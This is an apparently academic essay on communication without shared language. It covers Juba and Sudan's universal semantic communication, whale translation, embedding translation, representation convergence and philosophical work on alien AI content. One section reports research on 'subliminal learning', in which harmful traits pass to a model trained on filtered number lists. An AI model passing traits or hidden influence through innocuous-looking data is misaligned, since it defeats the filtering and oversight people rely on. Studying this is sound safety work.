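The nurse could plead with the paperclip maximiser in English. Without a shared language, she would first have had to find out whether it communicated at all, and if so, how. Davidson's interpreter also had to work out what Kurt's words meant, but the interpreter could stand beside him in the rain and assume that he was mostly right about the weather. Someone who picks up a radio signal from another star lacks this help, and a computer program that meets an unfamiliar program may lack it too.

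### Radio lessons for strangers

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other civilisations. A reply might take centuries, so the recipient would have to learn the language from the broadcast alone. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, describe how the lessons begin. The sender represents the number five with five pulses. To teach the sign for "equals", the sender transmits one pulse, the sign and one pulse, then five pulses, the sign and five pulses, and so on. After many examples, Freudenthal expects a "humanlike" recipient to notice that the two numbers always match. Later lessons use the signs already taught to introduce more abstract ones, until the sender can describe physics or tell simple stories.

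But the same examples also fit other meanings. Every number divides itself and no number is larger than itself, so a recipient who took the sign to mean "divides" or "is no larger than" would find every example true. Freudenthal could send more examples to exclude these readings, but the recipient would have to generalise from those as well. Juba and Sudan point out that he never defines how many examples make a concept "obvious". He also assumes that lists of examples can convey every concept worth sending. These assumptions are implicit in the word "humanlike", which roughly describes a recipient who will generalise as we do and recognise the pulses as a lesson.

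In a 1985 article, *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave a reason to expect such a recipient. Every intelligence has limited time, memory and materials, so it will favour ideas that achieve a lot with little effort. Minsky thought there are few such ideas, and that anything about as simple and useful as arithmetic would turn out to be arithmetic. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had once examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Nearly all of them stopped, erased their data or kept repeating the same steps, and the few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky expected aliens to need ideas of objects, causes and goals too, because planning without them would take too many resources.

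The experiment is decent evidence that counting is hard to avoid. It is weaker evidence about objects and causes, because no machine in it produced anything close to those concepts. Which machines count as simplest also depends on the notation used to describe them, much as AIXI's prior depends on its programming language. And a recipient who shares our arithmetic still has to work out which signals express it, such as whether a given signal means "equals" or "divides".

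### A question, a stranger and a way to check

Juba and Sudan asked what an agent hopes to gain from a conversation, and whether it could gain that without a common language. Their account doesn't use shared concepts. In their set-up, a user has a question it can't answer, and a server could answer it but uses a language the user doesn't know. The two take turns sending strings of 0s and 1s.

Nobody can learn anything from a server that stays silent or replies at random, so Juba and Sudan require the server to be helpful. A server is helpful if some efficient user could get the right answer from it at least two times in three, whatever messages it had received before. The condition about earlier messages excludes a server that secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses its answer if the coin lands heads. Someone who knew the tosses could use this server, but nobody else could discover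 that it was useful. The condition also excludes a server that falls silent forever after one wrong message.

A universal user is one that gets the right answer from every helpful server. Juba and Sudan also want it to be safe, so even a hostile server must not trick it into a wrong answer more than one time in three. (The user can repeat the whole process to make mistakes rarer.)

Suppose the user wants a factor of a 600-digit number, other than 1 and the number itself. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find one, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. The server can find factors, but the user lacks an interpreter, a program that turns the user's question into signals the server can use and the server's signals back into a number. So the user tries every possible interpreter in turn, starting with the shortest. One might send the number in binary and read the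 reply backwards. Most produce nonsense, or a number that leaves a remainder, and the user discards them. Eventually one produces a factor, which the user confirms by division.

The user can rely on this factor even if it has completely misread the server, because the factor divides the number exactly. The user must also avoid getting stuck on an interpreter that never finishes, so it runs each one for a short time at first and returns to it later with more time, while adding new ones to the list.

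If the right interpreter is 20 bits long, the user may have to try all 2^20 (about a million) strings of that length, which would take 17 minutes at a thousand a second. Finding a 40-bit interpreter would take up to 35 years, and a 60-bit one up to 37 million years. A line of computer code with 20 characters usually takes up 160 bits.

### How far checking can go

Juba and Sudan's main theorem concerns questions much harder than factoring. These questions belong to PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with no limit on time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

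An answer about Hex can't be checked with a single division, because the opponent has too many possible replies. But around 1990 computer scientists discovered that a weak computer can test such an answer by asking a powerful one a series of partly random questions. If the answer is false, the replies will almost certainly be inconsistent. The universal user therefore guesses both an interpreter and a yes-or-no answer, then tests the answer by questioning the server through that interpreter. If the test fails, either the interpreter or the answer was wrong, and the user tries the next pair. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, this works with every helpful server, in time polynomial in the length of the original question.

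Juba and Sudan also proved that no user can do this for a problem outside PSPACE. The argument in Sudan's (2009) slides, *Universal Semantic Communication*, uses a server that always gives the reply that will end the conversation soonest. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory could work out these replies and the user's final verdict. If the verdict were always right, that computer could solve the problem, so the problem would be in PSPACE. Therefore, for any problem outside PSPACE, some server leads the user to a wrong verdict.

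That server might simply be unhelpful, so one more step is necessary. Juba and Sudan alter it to answer properly whenever a message begins with a row of zeros longer than anything the user sends in that conversation. The altered server is helpful, because a user who knew about the zeros could get every answer from it. It still misleads the original user, who never sends them. (The proof assumes that if a server is in the class under discussion, so is the same server behind any efficient, reversible code.)

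Researchers had already found that a user who understands an all-powerful server but does not trust it can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan found the same limit for a user who may trust the server but doesn't understand it. A user with both trust and understanding could get the answer to any question, but a user lacking either one can use only the answers it can check.

The long search is also unavoidable in general. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular *k*-bit password. The right interpreter is only about *k* bits longer than it would be without the password, but the user may have to try 2^*k* passwords. Until the user finds the right one, it receives only blank replies, which it could have produced itself. If the user could always finish sooner, it could solve the problem without any server, and hardly anyone believes that efficient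 programs can solve every problem in PSPACE.

The running time is therefore polynomial in the length of the question but exponential in the length of the interpreter. For any particular server, the exponential part is a constant, so the user counts as efficient under the theorem even if it needs longer than the age of the universe to ask its first question. Sudan lists the slowness of the search among the main criticisms of the work, along with the objection that nobody wants to talk to a server that can solve every problem in PSPACE.

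### Sensing progress

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) answered the second criticism by allowing any goal. They added a referee, an imaginary third party that watches the world and decides whether the user has achieved its goal. The server no longer needs to be better at solving problems than the user, because it may be able to do something the user can't. For example, a laptop needs a printer to print a page, however good the laptop is at mathematics.

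The user must now be able to sense progress, meaning that it has some way to estimate the referee's verdict for itself. This sensing must be safe, which means that a user who is getting nowhere eventually receives a bad sign. It must also be viable, which means that at least one way of using the server keeps producing good signs. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one universal strategy works with every helpful server in the class. The laptop, for example, can try one file format after another and check what the printer produces. If it has no camera and the printer reports nothing back, it can't tell whether a format worked and could keep sending nonsense indefinitely.

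The user doesn't have to be certain before it acts. For goals that go on indefinitely, such as deciding every morning whether to take an umbrella, it can follow its current interpretation of the weather service and change it after getting wet. Goldreich and colleagues show that it will make only a limited number of mistakes, but one of them could still be very serious. A million wrong guesses do little harm to a printer, but an operator could hardly learn the controls of a nuclear reactor this way. As with the slot machines, trying things out is safe only if the agent can recover from what it tries, which the definition of a helpful server guarantees here.

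The need for sensing also limits what a user can aim at. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), Juba and Sudan distinguish what the user wants from what it can observe. A computer may want the printer to be in a state in which it would print any document correctly. It can never verify that, only that the printer has printed this document. They prove that a user can achieve a goal with every helpful partner if and only if it can verify a suitable related goal. By this standard, an agent that wanted to change a stranger's beliefs could aim only at the behaviour it expected the new beliefs to produce.

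Goldreich and colleagues compare their model to a "language game" that Wittgenstein described, in which a builder shouts "slab!", his assistant brings one, and the builder can see at once whether the word has worked. Wittgenstein suggested that in many cases the meaning of a word is its use, and Goldreich and colleagues likewise identify the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves. On this view, once the slab arrives, the builder has nothing more to find out. Sudan claims less for his theorems. Formally, they show only that the user has learned enough to get what it wanted, and do not guarantee that it has learned the server's language.

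### Guessing what a stranger would find natural

A random password on a server is meant to keep strangers out, so it seems unfair to blame a user for failing to get in quickly. But some strings work like passwords without being meant to exclude anyone. For example, files for a common type of printer begin with "%!PS-Adobe". A user who tried every string in order would probably never reach these ten characters, which take up 80 bits, but someone who knows about printers would try them almost immediately.

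Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, turned this observation into a theorem. The server has a probability distribution *Q* over the kinds of user it is meant to serve. The user has its own distribution *P* over the kinds of user it thinks a typical server would serve. To measure how far they agree, one takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each kind of user and adds these up:

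α(P, Q) = Σ min{P(u), Q(u)}

The user draws interpreters at random from *P* instead of trying them in order from the shortest. The user then needs time polynomial in 1/α and in the time the server takes with its intended users.

Suppose a laptop assigns equal probability to four printer formats, and the printer's designer had two equally likely formats in mind, only one of which is on the laptop's list. The smaller probability is 1/4 for the shared format and zero for all the others, so α is 1/4. The laptop needs about four draws on average to find the shared format. If two experts disagree about which formats are natural, the laptop can draw half its guesses from each expert's list, which slows it down only by a constant factor.

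Juba and Sudan think this explains why people usually understand one another quickly and sometimes don't. The account is plausible, but it brings back some of the common ground they had removed. A user who shares no expectations with the server must go back to trying everything. Shared priors therefore matter for communication as well as persuasion, at least when the parties have limited time.

| Assumption | Does the theory need it? | Reason |
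|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | No | Some program must connect the user's questions to the server's signals, but the two need not divide up the world alike |
| Trust | No | The user checks the answers |
| Communicative intentions | No | A server is helpful because of what it would send, whatever its reasons, so a printer qualifies |
| Turn-taking | Yes | Each party must know when the other has finished a message |
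| Helpfulness | Yes | Some user must already be able to succeed with this server |
| A checkable goal | Yes | The user has no other way to reject a wrong interpreter |

Juba and Sudan admit that turn-taking may be too much to assume between planets, and they hope to do without it. They also assume that the partner is helpful, which is a much larger assumption. A program that answers "no" to everything helps nobody with a hard question, and most of the programs on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds would be no better. So the theory shows that an agent with a checkable goal and enough time can get help from any partner that could have helped some other agent, but not that any two agents can communicate.

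### When nobody notices the mistake

Juba and Sudan also concede that some misunderstandings may last for ever. Suppose Alice and Bob speak different languages, and an interpreter gives each of them a dictionary in which "left" and "right" are swapped, as are "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" and every other such pair. Everything either of them says will make sense to the other. Juba and Sudan conclude that a conversation must count as successful in their theory if the parties cannot distinguish it from a successful one.

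The swap can last only if nothing Alice and Bob do together depends on it. If Bob were giving Alice directions, for example, she would turn the wrong way and fail to arrive, and they would discover the problem.

Even two parties who never meet might be able to work out by experiment which side the other calls "left". In 1957 physicists reported that certain radioactive nuclei in a magnetic field emit more electrons in one direction than in the other, which could not happen if the laws of physics were the same for left and right. Alice could repeat the experiment and compare her result with Bob's description, though the result would be reversed if she were made of antimatter. As in Sumpter's account of belief, the parties can settle what a word is about when they both respond to the same things.

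Juba and Sudan also suggest how two agents of equal ability could show that they understand something. Alice sends Bob a puzzle that is easy to set and hard to solve, such as the product of two very large prime numbers, and later sends him the primes. Bob can check them by multiplying, although he could not have found them himself. The same method could work in a one-way broadcast. A recipient who tried to compress the message would fail until the solution arrived, and would then find a much shorter description of the whole message. Juba and Sudan would treat this as a sign of intelligence. Unlike Lincos, the method does not require the recipient to guess what the sender thought was obvious.

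### Translating whales without a dictionary

Project CETI, a group that wants to understand sperm whales, has only recordings, so it cannot ask questions as Juba and Sudan's user can. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines whether whale recordings could be translated into English without a single example of a correct translation.

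"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both whale and English would give. Where English has no words for something, she might have to say "something about echolocation". The learner starts with a family of possible translators and a prior over how plausible each English text is as something a whale might say, then picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. This resembles the principle of charity, since the learner assumes that whales mostly make sense.

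A wrong translator will sooner or later produce translations that contradict each other. Suppose a whale says it has just returned from the reef and then mentions the turtles there. A wrong translator might have the whale returning from the deep ocean basin instead, which is a perfectly good sentence on its own. GPT-3 gave the correct and incorrect versions of this first remark about the same probability. But when the remark about turtles at the reef was added to each, the correct version was roughly 10,000 times as likely.

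To find out how much information a learner needs, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence reports a link between two things, such as which animal eats which. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences:

- "Bwytaodd siarc siarc"
- "Bwytaodd eog bennog"
- "Bwytaodd siarc eog"

In the English sentences, sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should mean "shark", even without relying on the similarity between the two words. "Eog" must then be "salmon", and "bennog" must be "herring".

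For this kind of language, they proved that the learner's error rate is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here *n* is the number of things that can be mentioned in English, *r* is the number that can be mentioned in the other language, and *m* is the number of recorded sentences. The average number of links per thing, *d*, measures how complex the language is. The common ground, α, is 1 if the two languages agree on all links and close to 0 if they hardly agree.

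More recordings reduce only the second part. The first part depends on the common ground and the complexity of the language. If the common ground halves, the language must be four times as complex to keep this part the same. A complex language is easier to translate than a simple one because a wrong translation has more chances to produce something absurd. If whales had only three calls, the learner might never be able to choose between the possible translations.

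The other kind of language has no structure. All it shares with human language is nonsense, things that neither whales nor people would say, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will turn some real whale remarks into nonsense, so the learner can reject that translator. Here the error depends on the length of the translator's description, compared with the complexity of the language and the share of texts that neither whales nor people would produce.

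Goldwasser and colleagues tested both results on artificial languages. In one experiment, the learner had to match nine things in one language to ten in another, which allows about 3.6 million translators. As the theory predicted, errors fell with more common ground and with more complex languages. Nobody had translated whale communication, however. The theorems show that the recordings contain enough information, but not that a computer could find the best translator in a reasonable time. They also assume that the mermaid's translator is in the family of translators the learner started with.

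It is also harder to tell whether the translation has worked when there is no goal to check. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. This is the left-and-right problem again, but it could affect every word.

### Translating between machines

A similar method has worked on real systems, though those systems had much more in common. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often 768, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce lists that look unrelated, and a list from one model is normally useless to another.

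In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a translator that learns to convert one model's lists into another's. They trained it on a million lists from each model, made from different passages, so it never saw the same text in both forms. The training imposed several conditions at once. A second network was trained to tell converted lists from genuine ones, and the translator was trained to produce lists that the second network would mistake for genuine. Converting a list to the other model's form and back had to return roughly the original. Lists that were close together or far apart had to remain so after conversion.

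They then tested it on passages from the same source, a set of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They converted a list from one model and looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine lists from the other. Across 20 combinations of five models, the closest match was the right passage in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts. When they removed any of the main conditions from the training, accuracy fell to zero.

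The result is impressive, but it depends on how similar the models and texts are. Three of the five models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation. On hospital records, which are very unlike Wikipedia, accuracy for pairs of models built differently was between 1 and 60 per cent, which is far better than chance but well short of a universal language. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from about zero to 72 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. In one test, it was 92 per cent with a million lists from the model being translated, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

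Jha and colleagues say they assumed that both models worked on text in a known language. Both models had also learned from human writing, with similar training objectives. An embedding model built by extraterrestrials might share none of this. The success of vec2vec is therefore evidence about systems that already share most of their background.

### Do all good models come to share a picture of the world?

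Jha and colleagues expected their method to work because of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they are all learning about the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains, treating images, text and brain activity as different projections of one reality. If the hypothesis were true of every capable system, those systems would share much of the common ground that Freudenthal had to assume.

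Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by measuring how often they give matching items the same neighbours. For example, if a vision model places a picture of a beach near pictures of a harbour and a lake, a language model might place the beach's caption near the captions of the harbour and the lake. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this was a lot or a little.

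The main dispute since then has been about measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that similarity scores can rise by chance when networks are larger, or when researchers compare many layers and report the best match. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. Similarly, two maps of a town might agree on which shops are next door to each other but not on the distances across town.

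Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in overall similarity because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge overall. Both sides accept that networks agree about which items are neighbours, and this agreement is probably enough for some kinds of translation.

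*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, while trained ones scored 0.612. An untrained model has learned nothing about the world, so its similarity to other models must come from how they are built. A measure that scores untrained models so highly may be a poor guide to shared knowledge, whether the score is high or low. The result therefore counts against the measure as well as the convergence hypothesis, and the lower score for trained models may not mean that learning drives models apart.

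The same study covered models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. It found that the models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on the hard problems that they tended to get wrong. The study compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems are similar even though species use what they see in very different ways. Two agents could therefore represent a scene similarly and still draw different conclusions from it.

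All these networks learned from photographs, captions and text that people had produced, so even perfect convergence between them would not show that a system with different senses and data would represent the world in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* adds that similarity between networks does not establish what their internal states represent.

### Owls in the numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, a way for one model to influence another that requires hardly any shared language but a great deal of other common ground. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time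 before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although no list had mentioned an animal.

The same method also passed on harmful traits. A model that had learned to give harmful advice wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Copies of the original model trained on the remaining numbers sometimes gave harmful advice too.

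The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different weights before the first was trained to have its trait. Numbers from one company's model did not pass a love of owls to another company's. The trait did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about two networks that start out identical and train in very small steps. If the second learns to imitate the first on any inputs at all, it moves towards the first or at least gets no further away.

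They demonstrated this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one output for each of the ten digits and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. One network learned to recognise digits. A second, with the same starting weights, was trained only to copy the first one's spare outputs when both were given random noise. It could then recognise more than half of a set of real digits, although it had never been trained on any. A network trained the same way from different starting weights could not do this.

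It would be odd to call this communication. Training on the lists changed the copy's weights, and this passed on the preference for owls because the first model's weights were almost the same. A model that started from different weights would learn from the same lists only how to write more numbers. The lists do not appear to contain a code that a reader could break, since a model did not pick up the trait when Cloud and colleagues put the lists into its prompt without training it on them. The process was not persuasion either, because the numbers gave the copy no reason to prefer owls.

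## Could an artificial agent mean things that we cannot say?

The lists of numbers that passed on a love of owls apparently contained no message to decode. A translator would face a different problem if a machine's output meant something that no human language could express. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar possibility in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him.

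### A lion with a good vocabulary

Just before this remark, Wittgenstein observed that a traveller can master the language of a strange country and still not understand the people. On one common reading, he meant that words get their meaning from the activities they belong to, which he called a form of life. If a lion said "Sorry I'm late", we would recognise the words but have no idea what he was apologising for, because lions don't keep appointments.

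The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) similarly say in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that what meanings do for us depends on facts about us that could have been different, such as that we perceive our surroundings, keep track of particular objects and exchange information. They are fairly optimistic about the lion, which resembles us in many of these ways. They see much less resemblance in the living ocean of Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals like ours.

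An AI system, they say, probably has no appetites or fears, which makes it less like us than a lion is. But people built it to do things that matter to them, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, so some of its abilities are more familiar to us than a pet's.

If forms of life can differ by degrees, Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is too strong as an unqualified claim. If a lion said that there was a zebra behind the hill, for example, we could check by looking there.

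### If nobody can translate it, is it a language?

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make good sense of the claim that distant cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, have different schemes. He counted two people as sharing a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all.

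Davidson believed that we could never have grounds for saying that we had found an untranslatable language. He was tempted by the very short argument that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. But he found this unsatisfactory as it stood, because it comes close to making "translatable by us" part of the definition of a language, which would be an anthropomorphic presumption. He wanted to argue for the conclusion rather than assume it.

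Davidson pointed out that speech depends on very specific beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must present himself as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how we could attribute such a belief to a stranger without translating his words. If a Saturnian whose language we could translate told us that she was translating Plutonian, which we can't understand, Davidson thought we would start to wonder whether we had translated her correctly. But if she read Plutonian messages every morning and then told us, correctly, where the next Plutonian ship would land, we would have good evidence that the messages meant something, even though we couldn't translate them ourselves.

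Davidson's other argument was about truth. It was directed against the view that anything that organises the world or fits experience is a language, whether or not we can translate it. He argued that a person organises a closet by arranging the things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to pick out things in the world, much as ours does. He also said that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he did not think we understand truth in a language apart from translation. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a theory of truth for German must imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German sentence, so we could not write such a statement for a language we could not translate.

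This shows that we could not state what would make a Plutonian sentence true. The sentence could still have truth conditions, since the Plutonians could state them in Plutonian.

Davidson accepted that one language may have a word that matches nothing in another, and that we can recognise such a gap if we can translate most of the rest of the language. But he thought that, because of the principle of charity, we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

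### Nine-year-olds and the theory of relativity

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this way of thinking makes reality depend on what we can think. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel was attacking the thesis that, necessarily, if something exists, it is possible for someone who counts as one of us to conceive that it exists. Roughly, a being counts as one of us if its mental capacities are not much greater or smaller than Nagel's own.

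Nagel imagined a world in which everyone permanently had the mind of a nine-year-old. They could never understand the general theory of relativity, but it could still be true. If one of them argued that there could be no truths beyond their grasp, he would be wrong, and we might be wrong to argue the same. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books compares us to a dog, which cannot understand calculus. A more advanced physics might need concepts equally far beyond us.

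Davidson could reply that he was discussing what counts as a language, and that a truth nobody expresses does not count against his view. Suppose, then, that two adults live among the nine-year-olds. The adults talk to the children about breakfast, and the children understand every word. The adults also talk to each other about gravity, which the children cannot understand, but the children notice that after these conversations the adults can predict an eclipse to the minute. The children therefore have excellent reasons to think that the talk they cannot understand is language too.

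Davidson can call this a local gap, because the talk about breakfast provides the background he requires, but the gap may include most of physics. His argument is therefore compatible with an artificial agent meaning a great deal that we can't say, as long as we understand enough of the rest to recognise it as a speaker.

### The birds, the patients and the weather

Alien content is meaning that an agent's states or outputs have but that none of our expressions has. Cappelen and Dever point out that we usually want AI systems to have familiar contents. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program wants its output to mean that a tumour is malignant, because doctors need to know that. But for some purposes we might want a system to find categories that we lack.

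In their example, people in one community have started to die younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. It identifies a crucial factor and points to instances of it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be a known parasite or a new disease that just needs a name. But it may fit none of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence", and then the researchers would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

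Davidson could accept this case. The researchers know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor, as we do with adjectives. They also know what it is sorting, since they have words for patients and birds. They lack only a word for the factor, and they might learn to use one from examples.

The second example, a system that makes maps of places and things, is harder to fit into his account. Its designers let it change its methods whenever it finds a better way to represent what matters. A map has no subject or predicate, and no words such as "all" or "not". As the system improves its methods, it may stop representing distances, times and political relations separately, and the meaning of each symbol may come to depend on all the others. Eventually nobody might be able to read the maps, or even recognise them as maps.

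Cappelen and Dever add that output in English would not guarantee familiar content. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" might be using our words to express contents of its own, perhaps ones that are neither true nor false. We would need an argument to show that the system means what we mean by those words.

Followers of Davidson may reply that radical interpretation will always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this:

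- An interpreter might see that the system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of her categories sorts them the same way.
- Radical interpretation works by finding beliefs, desires or rational actions, and the system might have none.

The second reason is more important. Davidson would say that something without beliefs cannot be speaking, so there is nothing to translate. Cappelen and Dever think that its outputs might still have contents, partly because it is a tool that serves its users' desires. So they disagree about whether only a believer can produce something meaningful, and no amount of data about birds and weather would settle that.

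### Bridging and integration

If translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to deal with alien content. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. For example, "ouch" expresses pain but does not describe anything, so it can't be false. Creatures whose language consisted only of descriptions could not translate it, but they could connect it with "I am in pain", which reports what "ouch" expresses. They would miss some of what "ouch" conveys, but could still tell when someone needed medical help.

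The adults in Nagel's world could do the same when they tell a nine-year-old that the Sun bends space as a heavy ball bends a rubber sheet. The child learns something that is useful in some of the same ways, even though he does not learn what the physicists mean. Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*" because it may not be communication in the strict sense.

People might also need a bridge to give a machine instructions. Cappelen and Dever use the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. If a system has no concept of injury, nobody can give it this rule as we understand it. Its designers could look for a concept it does have that depends on how well human lives are going, and use that concept to state a rule. This might work quite well in ordinary cases, but a rule that only approximately matched ours could fail badly in an unusual one.

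The other method is integration, in which we acquire the alien content ourselves. Suppose the researchers investigating early deaths introduce the word "gloobish". They could easily define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but they would learn very little from this definition. Cappelen and Dever compare it to inventing an English word that means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. Somebody who knows no Greek could use the word without learning anything about Homer.

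It would be better if "gloobish" simply meant the feature itself. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm", because they rely on others who can tell the difference. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether this would work with a machine. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her and thinking she knows more, and an AI system may not know anything or be a sensible object of respect. If the AI system's contents depend on how it interacts with its surroundings, the researchers could perhaps acquire them by working with it for long enough. They would have made some progress if they began to identify gloobish patients before the light flashed.

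Integration also requires minds that can hold the new content. Nagel's nine-year-olds could live with physicists all their lives and never acquire the concept of curved space, so they would always depend on bridging.

### What makes 550 a bad credit score?

To build a good bridge or acquire an alien content, we need some idea of what gives the system's states their meaning. A theory of this is called a metasemantics. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) starts with a more familiar case. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

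The bank shows her a diagram of a neural network with 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. The diagram contains nothing about credit. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. But its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, and adjusted it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given.

Cappelen and Dever argue that facts about SmartCredit's history and surroundings should explain what its outputs mean. This is a form of externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The best-known example is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to him. But philosophers designed their theories of meaning for people, and some require the speaker to have intentions, while others require perception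 and action. Cappelen and Dever try to keep the general idea of each theory and remove the features peculiar to humans. For example, the system's input could take the place of perception, and its output could take the place of action. If a theory requires the speaker to know something, it might be enough that the people who use the output come to know something.

In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever consider whether this goes far enough, because something quite different might give a machine's words their meaning. GPT-3 learned largely from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. Perhaps what it means by "snow is white" depends on how the archive's software selects and stores text, in a way that we can't fully understand.

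Cappelen and Dever use a pet rock to show that this freedom needs a limit. Alex claims that his rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that a rock has no beliefs and follows no conventions, he answers that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing meanings with recessions. A society without banks or jobs could still have a recession, if people bartered less and less. But a recession couldn't consist in everyone needing a haircut, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, whatever gives a state its content must help explain how the state can do what contents do, such as making an action reasonable or unreasonable.

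We can use this to test the unreadable maps. Suppose a delivery robot uses them, and somebody closes a bridge. If the next map is different and the robot takes another route, we have some reason to think the map represents the town. But if we shuffle the crystals in Alex's rock, nobody's behavior will change in any way related to snow. The test would not show what each symbol meant, but it would give us a reason to try to find out.

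### Does a chatbot's sentence mean what it says?

The suggestion about "snow is white" implies that we might misunderstand a chatbot even when it writes perfect English. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a case in which someone asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it produces the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They identify three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

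1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

The second claim comes from Paul Grice and his followers. Grice proposed in 1957 that a speaker means something if she intends to affect her listener, and intends him to be affected partly because he recognises this intention. If Ruth tells a visitor that Madrid is the capital of Spain, she wants him to believe it because he can see that she is trying to inform him. Later philosophers used intentions to explain much more. According to David Kaplan, if someone writes that he noticed a weird racket in the closet, only his intention determines whether he used the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment.

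Stone and Stojnić give reasons to think that chatbots lack such intentions. Developers train them to produce replies that score well on a model of what human raters prefer. This training doesn't ensure that a chatbot aims to convey any particular fact, let alone to do so by having its user recognise that aim. They think reasoning traces don't change this, because the same preferences still guide the final choice. The designers' intentions are also a poor substitute for the chatbot's own. A station sign can mean that a train is late because engineers designed it to display that information, but nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude should write this sentence about Madrid.

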